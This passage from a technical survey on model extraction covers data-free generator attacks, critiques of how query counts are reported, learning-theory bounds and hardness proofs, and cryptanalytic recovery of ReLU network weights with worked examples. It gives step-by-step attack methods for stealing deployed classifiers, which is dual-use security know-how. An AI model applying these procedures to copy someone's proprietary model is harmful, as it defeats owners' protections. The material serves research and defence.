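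Marich could not make up for an unsuitable pool, though. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.82% accuracy, it again beat the other rules, but its surrogate reached only 56.11% after querying 8,429 ImageNet photographs. Jagielski and colleagues got 87.98% on the same task from 250 queries. The comparison is rough, since they used a different network and received probabilities instead of labels, but the most obvious difference is that their copier had CIFAR-10 images.

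### Inputs from a generator

A copier with no suitable data at all can train a second network, the generator, to produce the inputs. Two attacks from 2021 do this: DFME, short for data-free model extraction, by Truong and colleagues, and MAZE, by Kariyappa and colleagues. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image x = G(z). The target f and the surrogate g both classify the image, and a loss L(x) measures how much their answers differ. The copier trains g to make L smaller and G to make it larger. An image on which f and g already agree teaches the surrogate little, so the generator is rewarded for finding images on which they don't. (*D-ADD* (2025) describes a variant in which the generator looks for images that get a confident answer.)

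Training the surrogate requires only the target's answers. Training the generator also requires the gradient of L, which is how fast the disagreement changes as each pixel changes. For an open model, one can calculate this gradient by working backwards through the layers. The target is closed, so the copier has to estimate the gradient from outputs alone, which is called zeroth-order gradient estimation. The simplest way is to change the image slightly and measure how much L changes.

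Changing one pixel value at a time would be expensive. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a single gradient would take 3,073 queries, including one for the original image. The copier can instead change all the values at once in a few random directions. Let d be the number of values, u₁ to u_m random directions of length 1, and ε a small step. The estimate is

gradient ≈ (d/m) · Σ [ (L(x + ε·u_i) − L(x)) / ε ] · u_i

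The fraction measures how steeply L rises in direction u_i. The formula multiplies each slope by its direction and by the number of values in the image, then averages the results. Suppose an image has only two values and the true gradient is (3, 1). The direction (1, 0) has slope 3 and contributes 2 · 3 · (1, 0) = (6, 0). The direction (0, 1) has slope 1 and contributes (0, 2). Their average is the true gradient, (3, 1). Either direction alone gives a poor estimate, and with 3,072 values and only a few directions the estimates are very noisy. But they are correct on average, so many noisy steps can still move the generator the right way. Because the copier owns the generator, it can calculate exactly how to adjust the generator's parameters to produce a given change in the image.

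Each estimate takes m + 1 queries. This form of the method needs scores, because with label-only access a tiny change to the image would almost never change the label, so nearly every measured slope would be zero.

A copier with no data therefore needs a very large number of queries. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), DFME and MAZE need millions, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets. Karmakar and Basu estimate that such a generator needs almost a million queries before its images are useful. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ran DFME against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 20 million queries, 400 times the number of images in the training set. The attack worked, and they count it among the few successful extractions by a copier with little or no suitable data. They also estimate that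 a random image has a one in ten million chance of resembling the data this classifier was built for, so the generator has to find such images by trial and error.

### The objection that the copier already had what it needed

Shafran and colleagues think papers usually judge attacks by the wrong measure, the number of queries compared with the number of examples the owner trained on. The MixMatch attack on CIFAR-10 used 200 times fewer queries than the target had training examples, but the copier held all 50,000 images, so it saved only on labels. Shafran and colleagues argue that paying people to label the images would often be cheaper than querying the target.

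To test how much the data contributes, researchers gave a copier a random share of the target's training set and let it query the target with only those examples. One target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy, and the other was a language model with 83.64% accuracy on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Share of training data held | CIFAR-10 surrogate | MNLI surrogate |
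|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |

They then trained the same surrogates on the true labels, without querying the target. The results were about the same as with label-only access, so in these experiments the target provided little more than labels. Full probabilities helped by around 4% when the copier had little data, but this advantage disappeared with more data.

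The copier could then add queries from other sources until the total equalled the size of the original training set. A copier that already held half the data gained at most 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on MNLI. Copiers with less data gained more, but usually not enough for a good copy. The two exceptions were DFME, which had 20 million queries, and a copier that used CIFAR-100, a dataset very similar to CIFAR-10.

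Shafran and colleagues explain why unrelated inputs help at all, using a classifier that separates two classes by a straight line, y = αx. The copier cares only about values of x between 20 and 80. If the same line continues outside that range, a couple of points anywhere will reveal α. If the boundary follows a different line on each side, points there don't help locate it within the range, and a copier who doesn't know where the range lies must learn five parameters instead of one. This may also explain why 959 CIFAR-10 photographs gave Karmakar and Basu a better surrogate for their logistic regression model for digits than 1,863 handwritten letters did. A linear model applies the same weights to every input, so a photograph can reveal them as well as a letter can.

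To test whether real attacks depend on this, Shafran and colleagues altered the targets. When the original model was not confident about an input, the altered target returned a false answer unrelated to the model's own prediction. The copier could not easily tell these answers from genuine ones. The extra queries then helped much less, and sometimes made the surrogate worse than one trained only on the copier's own data. The effect was weaker for some of the MNLI queries, which were similar enough to the real task to get genuine answers.

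Extraction can still be useful, since the argument has at least two limits. First, it concerns only accuracy. Shafran and colleagues explicitly leave aside fidelity, which includes reproducing the target's mistakes, and paid annotators cannot supply those. Second, it assumes that labels are cheap, which is plausible for images of cats and aeroplanes but less so for retinal scans. A clinic might have thousands of scans and no specialist with time to grade them, so it would need the target to label them.

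The objection means that readers can learn little from a published query count unless they also know what unlabelled data the copier held, whether its surrogate was pretrained and on what, and how well the same surrogate would have done with ordinary labels. The experiment with the billion-image target included that last comparison, and the 2-point gain it found is more informative than its count of 130,000 queries.

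### Comparing strategies under equal conditions

Zhao and colleagues write in their 2025 survey that how efficiently a surrogate can be trained depends heavily on the query strategy. Both this claim and the seemingly opposite finding of Shafran and colleagues can be right. Marich shows that selection matters a great deal within a given pool and on a small budget, while the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the pool matters more.

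Ranking the strategies across papers is hardly possible. Jagielski and colleagues got 86.51% on CIFAR-10 from 4,000 of the target's training images with plain supervised training. Shafran and colleagues got 79.21% from 5,000, against an almost equally accurate target. Better queries can hardly explain the 7-point gap, so it must come mostly from the networks and how they were trained. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, does not rank extraction methods for this reason. It recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each method needs to reach the same fidelity. It also warns that one request for an explanation may make the provider run the model many times, so papers should state whether they count requests or model runs.

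Tests of model extraction still give the copier some prior knowledge. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets with adaptive sampling, but sets aside 20% of each data set for the copier, so the queries come from the same source as the target's training data. *CREDIT* (2026) tests its defence against an attacker that sends random queries in the style of Knockoff Nets, which it describes as weaker but still realistic.

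For language models, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six attacks with the same query budget and a shared query pool. Attacks that use a fixed list all receive the same part of the pool, while two others generate their own queries within the budget. The paper trains a new surrogate for every configuration and reports capability and fidelity separately. However, each attack keeps its own training procedure, so differences in their results may come from the training rather than the queries.

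## How many queries are enough, and when is extraction provably infeasible?

Query counts from experiments hold for one attack, one target and one pool of data. Learning theorists try to prove something more general, namely how many queries are enough for every target of a certain kind, or how many no copier can do without. To do this, they fix four things in advance:

- a class of functions F that contains the target f, such as all linear classifiers with d features
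- a distribution D over inputs
- an error ε, the largest share of inputs from D on which the surrogate g may disagree with f
- a failure probability δ, the chance that bad luck leaves the copier with a worse surrogate than that

A method learns the class if, for every f in F, it produces with probability at least 1 − δ a surrogate for which

Pr[ g(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for example, the surrogate must reach at least 99% fidelity in at least 95% of runs. Theorists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

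A learner from random examples receives labelled inputs drawn from D and cannot choose which ones. A learner with chosen queries can ask for the label of any input, including inputs that D would never produce. Such a request is usually called a membership query. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied it alongside other types, such as the equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete function and finds out whether it is correct. In a middle case, the learner sees unlabelled inputs from D and picks some for labelling, as Marich does with its pool.

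*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) formalizes the link to extraction. In its definition, a copier knows the class F, sends at most q queries to a server that holds f, and succeeds if its surrogate has an error of at most ε. Any learner that chooses its own queries is then already an extraction attack, with the same number of queries and a success probability of at least 1 − δ, because the copier can run the learner and forward its queries to the server.

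This lets the copier use older results from learning theory. For example, Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm for learning decision trees over yes/no features from chosen queries can also extract such trees. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The link also helped in practice when Chandrasekaran and colleagues combined adaptive retraining with a selection rule from the active-learning literature. They copied support vector machines with curved boundaries using 5 to 224 times fewer queries than before.

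### Linear classifiers

The gain from choosing queries is easiest to calculate in two dimensions. *Privacy*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Vaikuntanathan, Ozer and Yun, 2026), gives an example in which inputs are spread evenly over a circle and the target separates them with a straight line through the centre. The copier does not know the line's angle. If the surrogate's line is off by an angle α, the two models disagree in two opposite wedges, which together cover α/π of the circle.

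Take random examples first. Turning the target's line by an angle of πε sweeps out wedges that cover a share ε of the circle. If the copier has at least one example in the wedges on each side of the line, any line that fits all its examples has an error of at most ε. The chance that n random examples all miss one side is (1 − ε)^n, or about e^(−εn), so the chance of missing either side is at most about 2e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

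n = (1/ε) · ln(2/δ)

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,700 examples. No method can avoid the factor 1/ε, because informative examples close to the line appear only about once in 1/ε draws.

A copier that chooses its queries can use the halving search from the threshold example. It first queries the point at angle 0, which has the opposite label to the point at angle π, so the label must change between them. Each further query halves the interval. After ten queries in all, the interval is π/512 wide. A line through its middle is off by at most π/1,024, so the error is certain to be below 0.001. For an error of one in a million, the copier needs 20 chosen queries or about 3.7 million random examples.

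With d features, the classic bound for random examples is of the order

(d/ε) · log(1/ε) + (1/ε) · log(1/δ)

whereas active learning can bring this down to about d · log(1/ε), leaving out smaller factors. A counting argument shows why one can't expect much better. A direction in d dimensions has d − 1 unknown angles. If the copier has to determine each to a precision of ε, it must distinguish about (1/ε)^(d−1) candidates, and a yes/no answer can at best halve them. For 100 features and ε = 0.001, this takes about 990 queries. The random-example bound is at least 100,000 for the same case, before its logarithmic factor.

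An algorithm by Alabdulmohsin and others comes close to that minimum. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that it needed approximately 2d · log(1/ε) queries in experiments, or about 1,400 in this example if the logarithm is natural, but this is not a proven bound. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' own tests, most linear classifiers cost $0.09 to extract, which is 900 queries at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction.

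These savings depend on several assumptions. The target must belong to the class the copier assumes, because the bounds do not apply to a target whose boundary is slightly curved. Its answers must also be reliable, since one false answer permanently sends a halving search into the wrong half. A copier that can only choose among natural inputs also needs an assumption about their distribution. The d · log(1/ε) bound holds, for example, if D is log-concave, a family that includes the normal distribution and the uniform distribution on any convex shape.

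A copier that invents its own inputs doesn't need such an assumption, but then the error may measure something else. Alabdulmohsin and his co-authors, for example, measure the distance between the surrogate's weights and the target's. A surrogate with nearly correct weights can still disagree with the target on many real inputs if most of them lie very close to the boundary.

### When the saving is in computing time

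Chosen queries can also help a copier that has plenty of labels. The example in Vaikuntanathan and colleagues' notes is a target with a secret n-bit string s. It takes another n-bit string a, counts the positions where both strings have a 1, and returns 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. With a small probability p, it flips the answer.

A number of random examples proportional to n contains enough information to identify s, but finding s is hard. The obvious method tries all 2^n strings, and even the best known algorithm takes time on the order of 2^(n/log n) and needs about that many examples.

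The problem becomes easy when the copier can choose its queries. To learn the fifth bit of s, the copier queries a random string a and then the same string with its fifth bit flipped. Without noise, the two answers differ exactly when the fifth bit of s is 1. Noise can flip an answer, so the copier repeats this with new random strings and takes a majority vote. For n = 100 and p = 0.1, a pair gives the right result 82% of the time. With 41 pairs per bit, or 8,200 queries, the copier recovers the whole string with a probability above 99%. Exhaustive search would have to consider about 10^30 candidates.

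### Small networks that need billions of queries

Jagielski and colleagues prove that no copier can efficiently extract every neural network up to functional equivalence, even if the target returns its logits. They construct networks that return zero almost everywhere. Three ReLU units can produce a tent-shaped function of one feature x, which is zero outside an interval from a to b and peaks at its midpoint:

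ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b) − 2 · ReLU(x − (a+b)/2)

The network has one such tent for each of k features, so it is 3k units wide. It adds the tents together, subtracts k − 1, and returns the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If each tent has a height of 1, the sum can only exceed k − 1 when all k features are inside their intervals. (The printed proof divides each tent by b − a, which gives a height of only one half. Dividing by half of b − a repairs it.)

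Suppose each feature takes p possible values and each interval is just wide enough for one of them. The network's only non-zero region could then be in any of p^k places. A query that returns zero rules out one place and gives no information about the others, so in the worst case the copier needs on the order of p^k queries. For pixels with p = 256 and k = 4, that is about 4.3 billion queries for a network with only 12 units in its hidden layer, and three more units would multiply the number of queries by 256. At $0.0001 per query, the 4.3 billion queries would cost about $430,000.

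This bound counts queries, so unlimited computing power would not help. It assumes that the copier sees only inputs and outputs. Jagielski and colleagues mention an earlier attack that avoided this limit by measuring the power consumption of the chip that ran the network.

The bound also applies only to functional equivalence. A surrogate that always returns zero would have a fidelity of more than 99.9999999% on uniformly drawn inputs without making any queries. That is good enough for most purposes, but not for an auditor looking for an input that triggers hidden behaviour.

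Checking a finished copy can also be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether two networks compute the same function, even with both sets of weights. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. One network always returns zero. The other takes a yes/no feature for each number, adds up the selected numbers and applies a tent-shaped function that peaks at the total and is zero at every other whole number. The networks therefore differ on some input exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 and a total of 16, they differ when the input selects 3 and 13. No efficient general method is known for finding such an input when the list is long.

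### Deep random networks

A separate negative result about fidelity applies to a restricted type of learner, the statistical-query learner, which learns only from approximate averages over examples and never from a single example. In each query, the learner specifies a property of labelled examples, such as "the third feature is positive and the label is 1", and receives an estimate of how often it holds over D, accurate to within a tolerance τ. According to *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022), about 1/τ² random examples are enough to simulate one such query. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, largely works like a statistical-query learner because each step uses an average over many examples.

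In *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019) apply this model to networks of depth h with random weights, whose units output only +1 or −1. They prove that a statistical-query learner needs a number of queries exponential in h to predict such a network's output much better than guessing. With only polynomially many queries, the learner's advantage over a 50% success rate shrinks exponentially with depth.

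The reason is that random layers make similar inputs less similar. If c is the cosine of the angle between two inputs, its expected value after one more layer is (2/π) · arcsin(c). A cosine of 0.9 falls to about 0.71 after one layer, 0.51 after two and 0.14 after five. In a very wide network, it is about 0.015 after ten layers, so the inputs are almost at right angles and their outputs are almost unrelated. The average correlation between the network's output and any fixed pattern the learner might test is then close to zero. If the tolerance is larger than that correlation, every query returns much the same answer whatever the weights are.

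Das and colleagues also trained surrogates on random targets 2 to 20 layers deep, with 10 million examples for each target. Each surrogate had at least as many layers and units as its target. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUC was close to 1 for shallow targets and fell to 0.5 for deep ones. With sigmoid units, which return smooth values between 0 and 1, it was still 0.95 at 11 layers but collapsed for deeper targets. Larger surrogates made no significant difference.

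That paper only conjectured the exponential bound for ReLU networks. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) later extended the bound to more types of unit, provided the activation function meets a certain condition and the network is wide enough.

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that most learning-based extraction will share this inefficiency unless the copier assumes something about the target that distinguishes it from a deep random network. This is plausible for copiers that query a fixed set of inputs and then train by gradient descent. But the proof does not cover copiers that choose their inputs and examine individual answers, and those can do far better on some problems.

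The secret-string target shows how much better a copier can do by choosing its queries. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* restates an older theorem about classes that contain N nearly uncorrelated functions. To beat guessing by more than a tiny margin, a statistical-query learner needs either at least ½ · N^(1/3) queries or a tolerance τ so small that 1/τ is at least that large. Strings of 100 bits give 2^100 such functions, so that threshold is about 5 billion. The copier with chosen queries needed 8,200 queries, even with noisy answers.

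### Targets with cryptography inside

Choosing the queries does not always help much. Angluin and Kharitonov (1995), in *When won't membership queries help?*, showed that if certain encryption schemes are secure, even a copier that can query any input must fail on some classes of functions.

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. The strongest systems withstand a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker can have any strings decrypted before receiving a newly encrypted bit to guess. Angluin and Kharitonov point out that this attacker is a learner with chosen queries. Its target is the decryption function, its queries are decryption requests, and it can also make labelled examples by encrypting bits itself. If it could learn to predict the target, it could break the encryption. Therefore, any class of functions that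 can express such a system's decryption compactly cannot be learned in polynomial time.

They show that, if at least one of three problems is intractable, such classes include Boolean formulas and shallow circuits of threshold units, which are closely related to neural networks. The three problems include inverting RSA encryption and factoring certain large integers.

Angluin and Kharitonov also show that choosing queries can be useless even where nobody knows whether learning is possible. They prove that two common types of logical formula are either learnable without chosen queries or not learnable even with them, if suitably strong one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert). Their proof uses digital signatures. Suppose a target returns 0 for every input without a valid signature. Random examples may arrive with signatures, but the copier cannot forge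 one for a new input, so all its new queries return 0. Chosen queries do help with finite automata, machines that read a string symbol by symbol and move between a fixed number of states. An efficient algorithm can learn them with chosen queries, but learning them without such queries is as hard as breaking certain cryptographic systems.

Similar barriers exist for neural networks. Efficient algorithms can extract ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but Vaikuntanathan and colleagues remark that these algorithms do not extend to deeper networks in general. A ReLU network of low depth can implement a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones without the key. If the network is carefully designed, querying it at inputs between the intended ones does not reveal the key either. The notes state this without a full proof.

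These cryptographic results limit computing time, not the number of queries. A copier with unlimited computing power could try every key against a modest number of answers, but it would still fail on the networks with a single non-zero region.

### What the proofs mean for trained networks

A worst-case result means that no method works efficiently on every member of a class. Individual networks may still be easy to copy, and there is good evidence that many are. The house-number classifier, for example, took only 4,000 queries to copy with high fidelity. Networks with random weights or hidden encryption are poor models of such a target.

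Trained networks should also be easier to extract than deep random ones. The owner trained the target by gradient descent on a limited set of examples, so gradient descent can learn at least the main part of the function from such data. A copier with similar inputs can do much the same using the target's labels. Nobody could have learned a deep random network by training on its outputs. This argument applies more to accuracy than to fidelity.

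The proofs are most useful for checking claims about extraction. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attack that efficiently achieves functional equivalence must rely on assumptions that exclude their pathological networks. Readers can ask whether a given target satisfies them.

### The neural tangent kernel and a measure of risk

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, try to predict how easily attackers could copy a particular trained network. They use the neural tangent kernel, a theory of very wide networks. Training changes each weight of such a network so little that one can approximate its output by a linear function of the changes:

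f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f_θ₀(x)

Here θ₀ are the weights before training, θ are the weights after training, and ∇f_θ₀(x) is the gradient, which gives the effect of each weight on the output for input x. The kernel k(x, x′) is the product of the gradients at two inputs and measures how strongly training on one affects the output for the other.

This turns extraction into a linear problem again. The analysis favours the copier, who has the target's unlabelled training inputs, its architecture, its initial weights θ₀, all its probabilities and an unlimited budget. The copier only has to find the weight change θ − θ₀, and each query reveals the part of that change that lies along the gradient at the queried input. Suppose there are two weights, which changed by 3 and 4. If the first query's gradient points along the first weight, the surrogate's weights change by (3, 0). Adding a second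 query whose gradient points in another direction gives the full change, (3, 4).

From this, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the share of inputs on which surrogate and target disagree. Its most important part is a quantity they call model recovery complexity,

MRC = cᵀ Θ⁻¹ c

where c lists how much training changed the target's outputs on the training inputs, and Θ is the table of kernel values for all pairs of those inputs. A lower value should mean an easier target. They describe it as a distance between the weight changes of target and surrogate. By their own algebra, it is instead the squared length of the part of the target's weight change that the queries can reveal, or roughly how far the surrogate has to move from its starting point. In the example with two weights, it would be 9 after the first query and 25 after the second.

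The experiments on real networks had to depart from the theory in several ways. They used only 400 of the CIFAR-10 training images, because the full table would take more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. The kernel was calculated after training instead of before, because training changes it in networks of ordinary width, and the table was adjusted where it could not be inverted reliably.

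They then extracted 16 network architectures from four families on each of five data sets, and tested whether MRC could predict which of two targets had the higher fidelity. Guessing would be right half the time. They compared MRC with a much simpler predictor, the target's accuracy. In each case, they trained a small neural network on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

| Pairs of targets | Target's accuracy alone | MRC alone | Both |
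|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 53.70% | 88.89% | 79.63% |
| Different families | 89.78% | 55.38% | 93.01% |
| All | 85.00% | 70.42% | 89.58% |

MRC was useful within a family, where accuracies hardly differ. Three ResNet networks had accuracies of 90.94%, 91.66% and 92.41% on CIFAR-10, while the fidelity of their surrogates fell slightly, from 81.35% to 80.31%. MRC rose across the three, as the theory predicts. The evidence is limited, however, because the test set was a fifth of the 270 same-family pairs, or only 54. The 270 also included each pair in both orders, so unless the researchers kept the two versions together, the predictor may have seen the reverse of a test pair in training.

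Over all pairs, adding MRC to accuracy raised the share predicted correctly by less than 5 percentage points. The gain was even smaller against weaker copiers, although Zhang and colleagues intend MRC to work for any attack. When the copier received only labels, accuracy alone predicted 91.67% of all pairs correctly, MRC alone predicted 51.67%, and the two together predicted 92.08%.

Accuracy may predict fidelity so well partly because two models that are usually right must usually agree. A high score on this test may therefore reflect an easy task as much as a target that is easy to copy.

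## When can a model's parameters be calculated instead of learned?

A copier who knows what kind of formula the target uses may be able to solve for its parameters instead of training a surrogate, because each answer gives an equation in those parameters. This is easiest for simple models that return precise scores. Since 2020, researchers have extended this approach to neural networks with several hidden layers, using methods from code-breaking.

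### Solving for a logistic regression

A logistic regression model has one weight for each of its d features and a constant called the bias, b. It gives an input x the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Taking the log-odds of this probability undoes the exponential:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w · x + b

The right-hand side is linear in the d + 1 unknowns, so each query gives one linear equation. If the equations are linearly independent, d + 1 queries are enough to solve for the unknowns.

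Suppose the hidden weights are (2, −1) and the hidden bias is 0.5. Three queries reveal them:

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | first weight = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | second weight = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

No query depends on an earlier answer, so the copier can send them all in one batch. When Tramèr and colleagues used this method to copy two-class models trained on several data sets, the surrogates agreed with the targets on every input tested, and the surrogates' probabilities differed from the targets' by less than a billionth on average.

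A model with c classes has c · (d + 1) unknowns. Each query returns c probabilities, but the softmax makes each probability depend on every class's parameters, so the equations are no longer linear and the copier has to solve them numerically. This still works well because the loss can be given a single minimum. On every multiclass data set tested, as many queries as unknowns were enough for a perfect copy. On one census task with 530 unknowns, a copy made with 265 queries agreed with the target on 99.96% of held-out records.

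A hidden layer makes the equations harder to solve, because the numerical search can get stuck in a solution that fits poorly. In practice, solving them is then much the same as training a surrogate on probabilities. For the small census network mentioned earlier, with 2,225 unknowns, the copy's agreement with the target on uniform inputs rose to 99.99% with five times as many queries as unknowns.

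The unknowns can include private data. Kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model, stores some of its training examples and compares every new input with them. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model on 20 images of handwritten digits and solved 50,000 equations for its 1,490 unknowns. The solution contained images that resembled the stored digits.

### Tracing the paths of a decision tree

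A decision tree gives the same answer to every input that reaches the same leaf (the end of a branch), so there is no smooth formula to solve. But on BigML, the confidence value depended on the training records in the leaf, so the label and confidence value together often identified which leaf an input had reached.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate their path-finding attack with a decision tree that uses an object's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour. A red object of size 50 reaches leaf 2. Keeping the colour fixed, the copier tries sizes 0 and 100 and gets the fingerprints of leaves 1 and 5. It then uses binary search to find that the answer changes at sizes 40 and 60. It also tries the other colours and finds that only red leads to leaf 2, so the rule for that leaf is "red, and larger than 40 but no larger than 60". The copier repeats this from inputs that reached other leaves until it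 finds no new ones.

BigML also accepted queries with missing features and returned the result for the last node the query could reach. An empty query therefore gives the result for the root. The copier then fills in one feature at a time, and only the feature that the root tests changes the result. The copier repeats this at each level of the tree. For the largest tree, with 318 leaves, incomplete queries reduced the number of queries needed from 101,057 to 29,609. They also helped when leaves shared fingerprints. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 different fingerprints. The first method missed many of its splits, and the resulting copy matched the tree on 86.40% of uniformly random inputs. With incomplete queries, the copy matched on all of them after 4,013 queries.

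In their online tests, the researchers copied a BigML credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves using 1,150 queries in about ten minutes. Amazon's service was a little harder to copy because it sorted numerical features into bins before applying a logistic regression, and Amazon did not disclose the bin boundaries. The researchers found them with line searches. The service also treated a missing feature as zero, so a query with only one feature filled in gave an equation with one unknown. Copying a model trained on the census data took 1,485 queries, which cost 15 cents. Where the documentation did not describe the model, the researchers guessed what it was, extracted a copy and checked whether it matched.

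### A ReLU network with one hidden layer

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias and returns the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. While no unit switches between zero and positive, the network is a linear function. Its graph therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, where units switch. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes how to recover the weights from these creases. Earlier work, including that of Jagielski and colleagues, described the method for networks with one hidden layer.

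Take a target with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 4

The copier knows that there are two ReLU units but none of the nine numbers, and sees the exact output.

The copier first looks for switching points along a line, here x₂ = 0. Two queries very close together give the slope at any point. At x₁ = −3 the output is 4 and the slope is 0. At x₁ = 5 the output is 1 and the slope is 1, so at least one unit has switched in between. If only one had, the two straight pieces would meet at its switching point, but they meet at x₁ = 8, outside the interval, so there must be more than one. The copier splits the interval at x₁ = 1, where the output is 0 and the slope is −2. This piece meets its neighbours at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 2. Querying those two points gives exactly the outputs the straight pieces predict, 4 and −2, so the copier has found both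 switching points.

Next, the copier measures the full gradient (the slope in each input direction) just before and just after each switching point, and subtracts:

| Switching point | Gradient before | Gradient after | Difference | Weights, up to a factor | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 2) | (−2, 2) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| (2, 0) | (−2, 2) | (1, 8) | (3, 6) | (1, 2) | −2 |

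Every other unit contributes the same amount on both sides, so subtracting one side from the other leaves only the switching unit's weights multiplied by its weight in the last layer. The copier can choose any scale for these weights, such as setting the first to 1. The bias then follows because the unit's weighted sum must be zero at the switching point.

The crease doesn't show which side the unit is active on. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), a unit with all its signs reversed makes the same crease, and the two versions differ only by a linear function. To find the sign of the second unit in the table, the copier starts at (2, 0) and moves in a direction that leaves the other unit's sum unchanged, here (1, 1). The output is −2 at (2, 0), 7 at (3, 1) and still −2 at (1, −1), so the unit is inactive towards (1, −1) and (1, 2) has the right sign. The same test confirms the sign of (1, −1) for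 the other unit. The test works if there are at least as many inputs as hidden units. Otherwise the copier may not be able to change one unit's sum without changing the others.

Only the last layer's parameters, 3, −2 and 4, are still unknown. The copier can now calculate both hidden units' outputs for any input, so each query gives a linear equation in these parameters. Three suitable queries would be enough here, and the copier has already made them. With real networks, it uses more queries and finds the least-squares solution, which minimizes the total squared error, to reduce the effect of rounding.

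The search depends on random lines crossing every unit's crease. It fails on the networks in the worst-case proofs because their output changes only within a tiny region, which random lines are unlikely to cross.

### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, a first-layer unit still switches along a flat surface, but a second-layer unit's surface bends wherever it crosses a first-layer unit's surface, because the first-layer unit turns on or off there. Rolnick and Körding (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used these bends to work out which layer each unit belongs to. Their theory covered deep networks, but according to Carlini and colleagues, their implementation worked only for the first two layers.

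Carlini and colleagues recover one layer at a time, and use each recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next. At first the copier doesn't know which layer each switching point belongs to, so it treats them all as first-layer points and calculates weights from each. Points from the same first-layer unit give the same weights wherever they lie. Points from deeper layers give results that rarely agree, so the copier sets them aside for now.

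From the second layer on, the copier can't set a unit's inputs freely. At a typical point, about half of the units in the previous layer return zero, so the weights attached to them have no effect. Each switching point therefore gives only some of a unit's weights, up to a common scale factor. One point might give (1, −2, 0.5, ?) and another (?, −8, 2, 6). The second list is four times the first in the two entries they share, so both probably belong to the same unit. Dividing the second list by four and combining it with the first gives (1, −2, 0.5, 1.5).

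Determining each unit's sign was the main obstacle. If a layer is wider than the one before it, the sign test no longer works, so Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs. There are about a million combinations for 20 units and 10^77 for 256, so the computing time grows exponentially with the width, although the number of queries grows only linearly.

Rounding errors also build up from layer to layer. An error of about 10^-6 in the first layer could become 10^-4 in the second and prevent recovery of the third. To reduce these errors, the copier uses the layers recovered so far to predict where a unit should switch, searches nearby for the real switching point and solves for the weights again. This typically reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about 3 × 10^-5 to 3 × 10^-11.

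*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) replaced the exhaustive search for signs with polynomial-time methods, and reported results for a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, or 1.2 million parameters. However, *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that these experiments assumed the copier already had every weight except for the signs. Recovering those weights turned out to be the harder problem. In *Beyond Slow Signs*, an attack on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units recovered only 6 of the 16 units in the fourth layer and none in the eighth within 36 hours, even though it was given all earlier layers.

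Liu and colleagues found two reasons for this. Sometimes the switching points for a unit are too similar to determine all of its weights, and the calculation returns wrong values instead of failing. They address this by collecting more varied points. Switching points from deeper layers can also agree with one another by chance and be mistaken for a unit in the layer under attack. This is mostly a problem in narrow networks. In a network with 256 units per layer, only 3 of 189 candidate groups came from the wrong layer.

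They also made the signs more reliable. Near a given input, the copier can solve for how strongly each unit in the layer influences the output, and an inactive unit has no influence. There are often too few equations, so they make up the shortfall with the 2024 method's highest-confidence signs. In a test on the network with 256 units per layer, again with earlier layers given, the combined method failed on no units, compared with 15 for the most successful of the 2024 sign methods.

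With these changes, the attack recovered networks with eight hidden layers of 8 units from scratch. This took under 2 hours for a network trained on handwritten digits and about 20 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10. With 16 units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer because rounding errors had made the recovered weights too imprecise.

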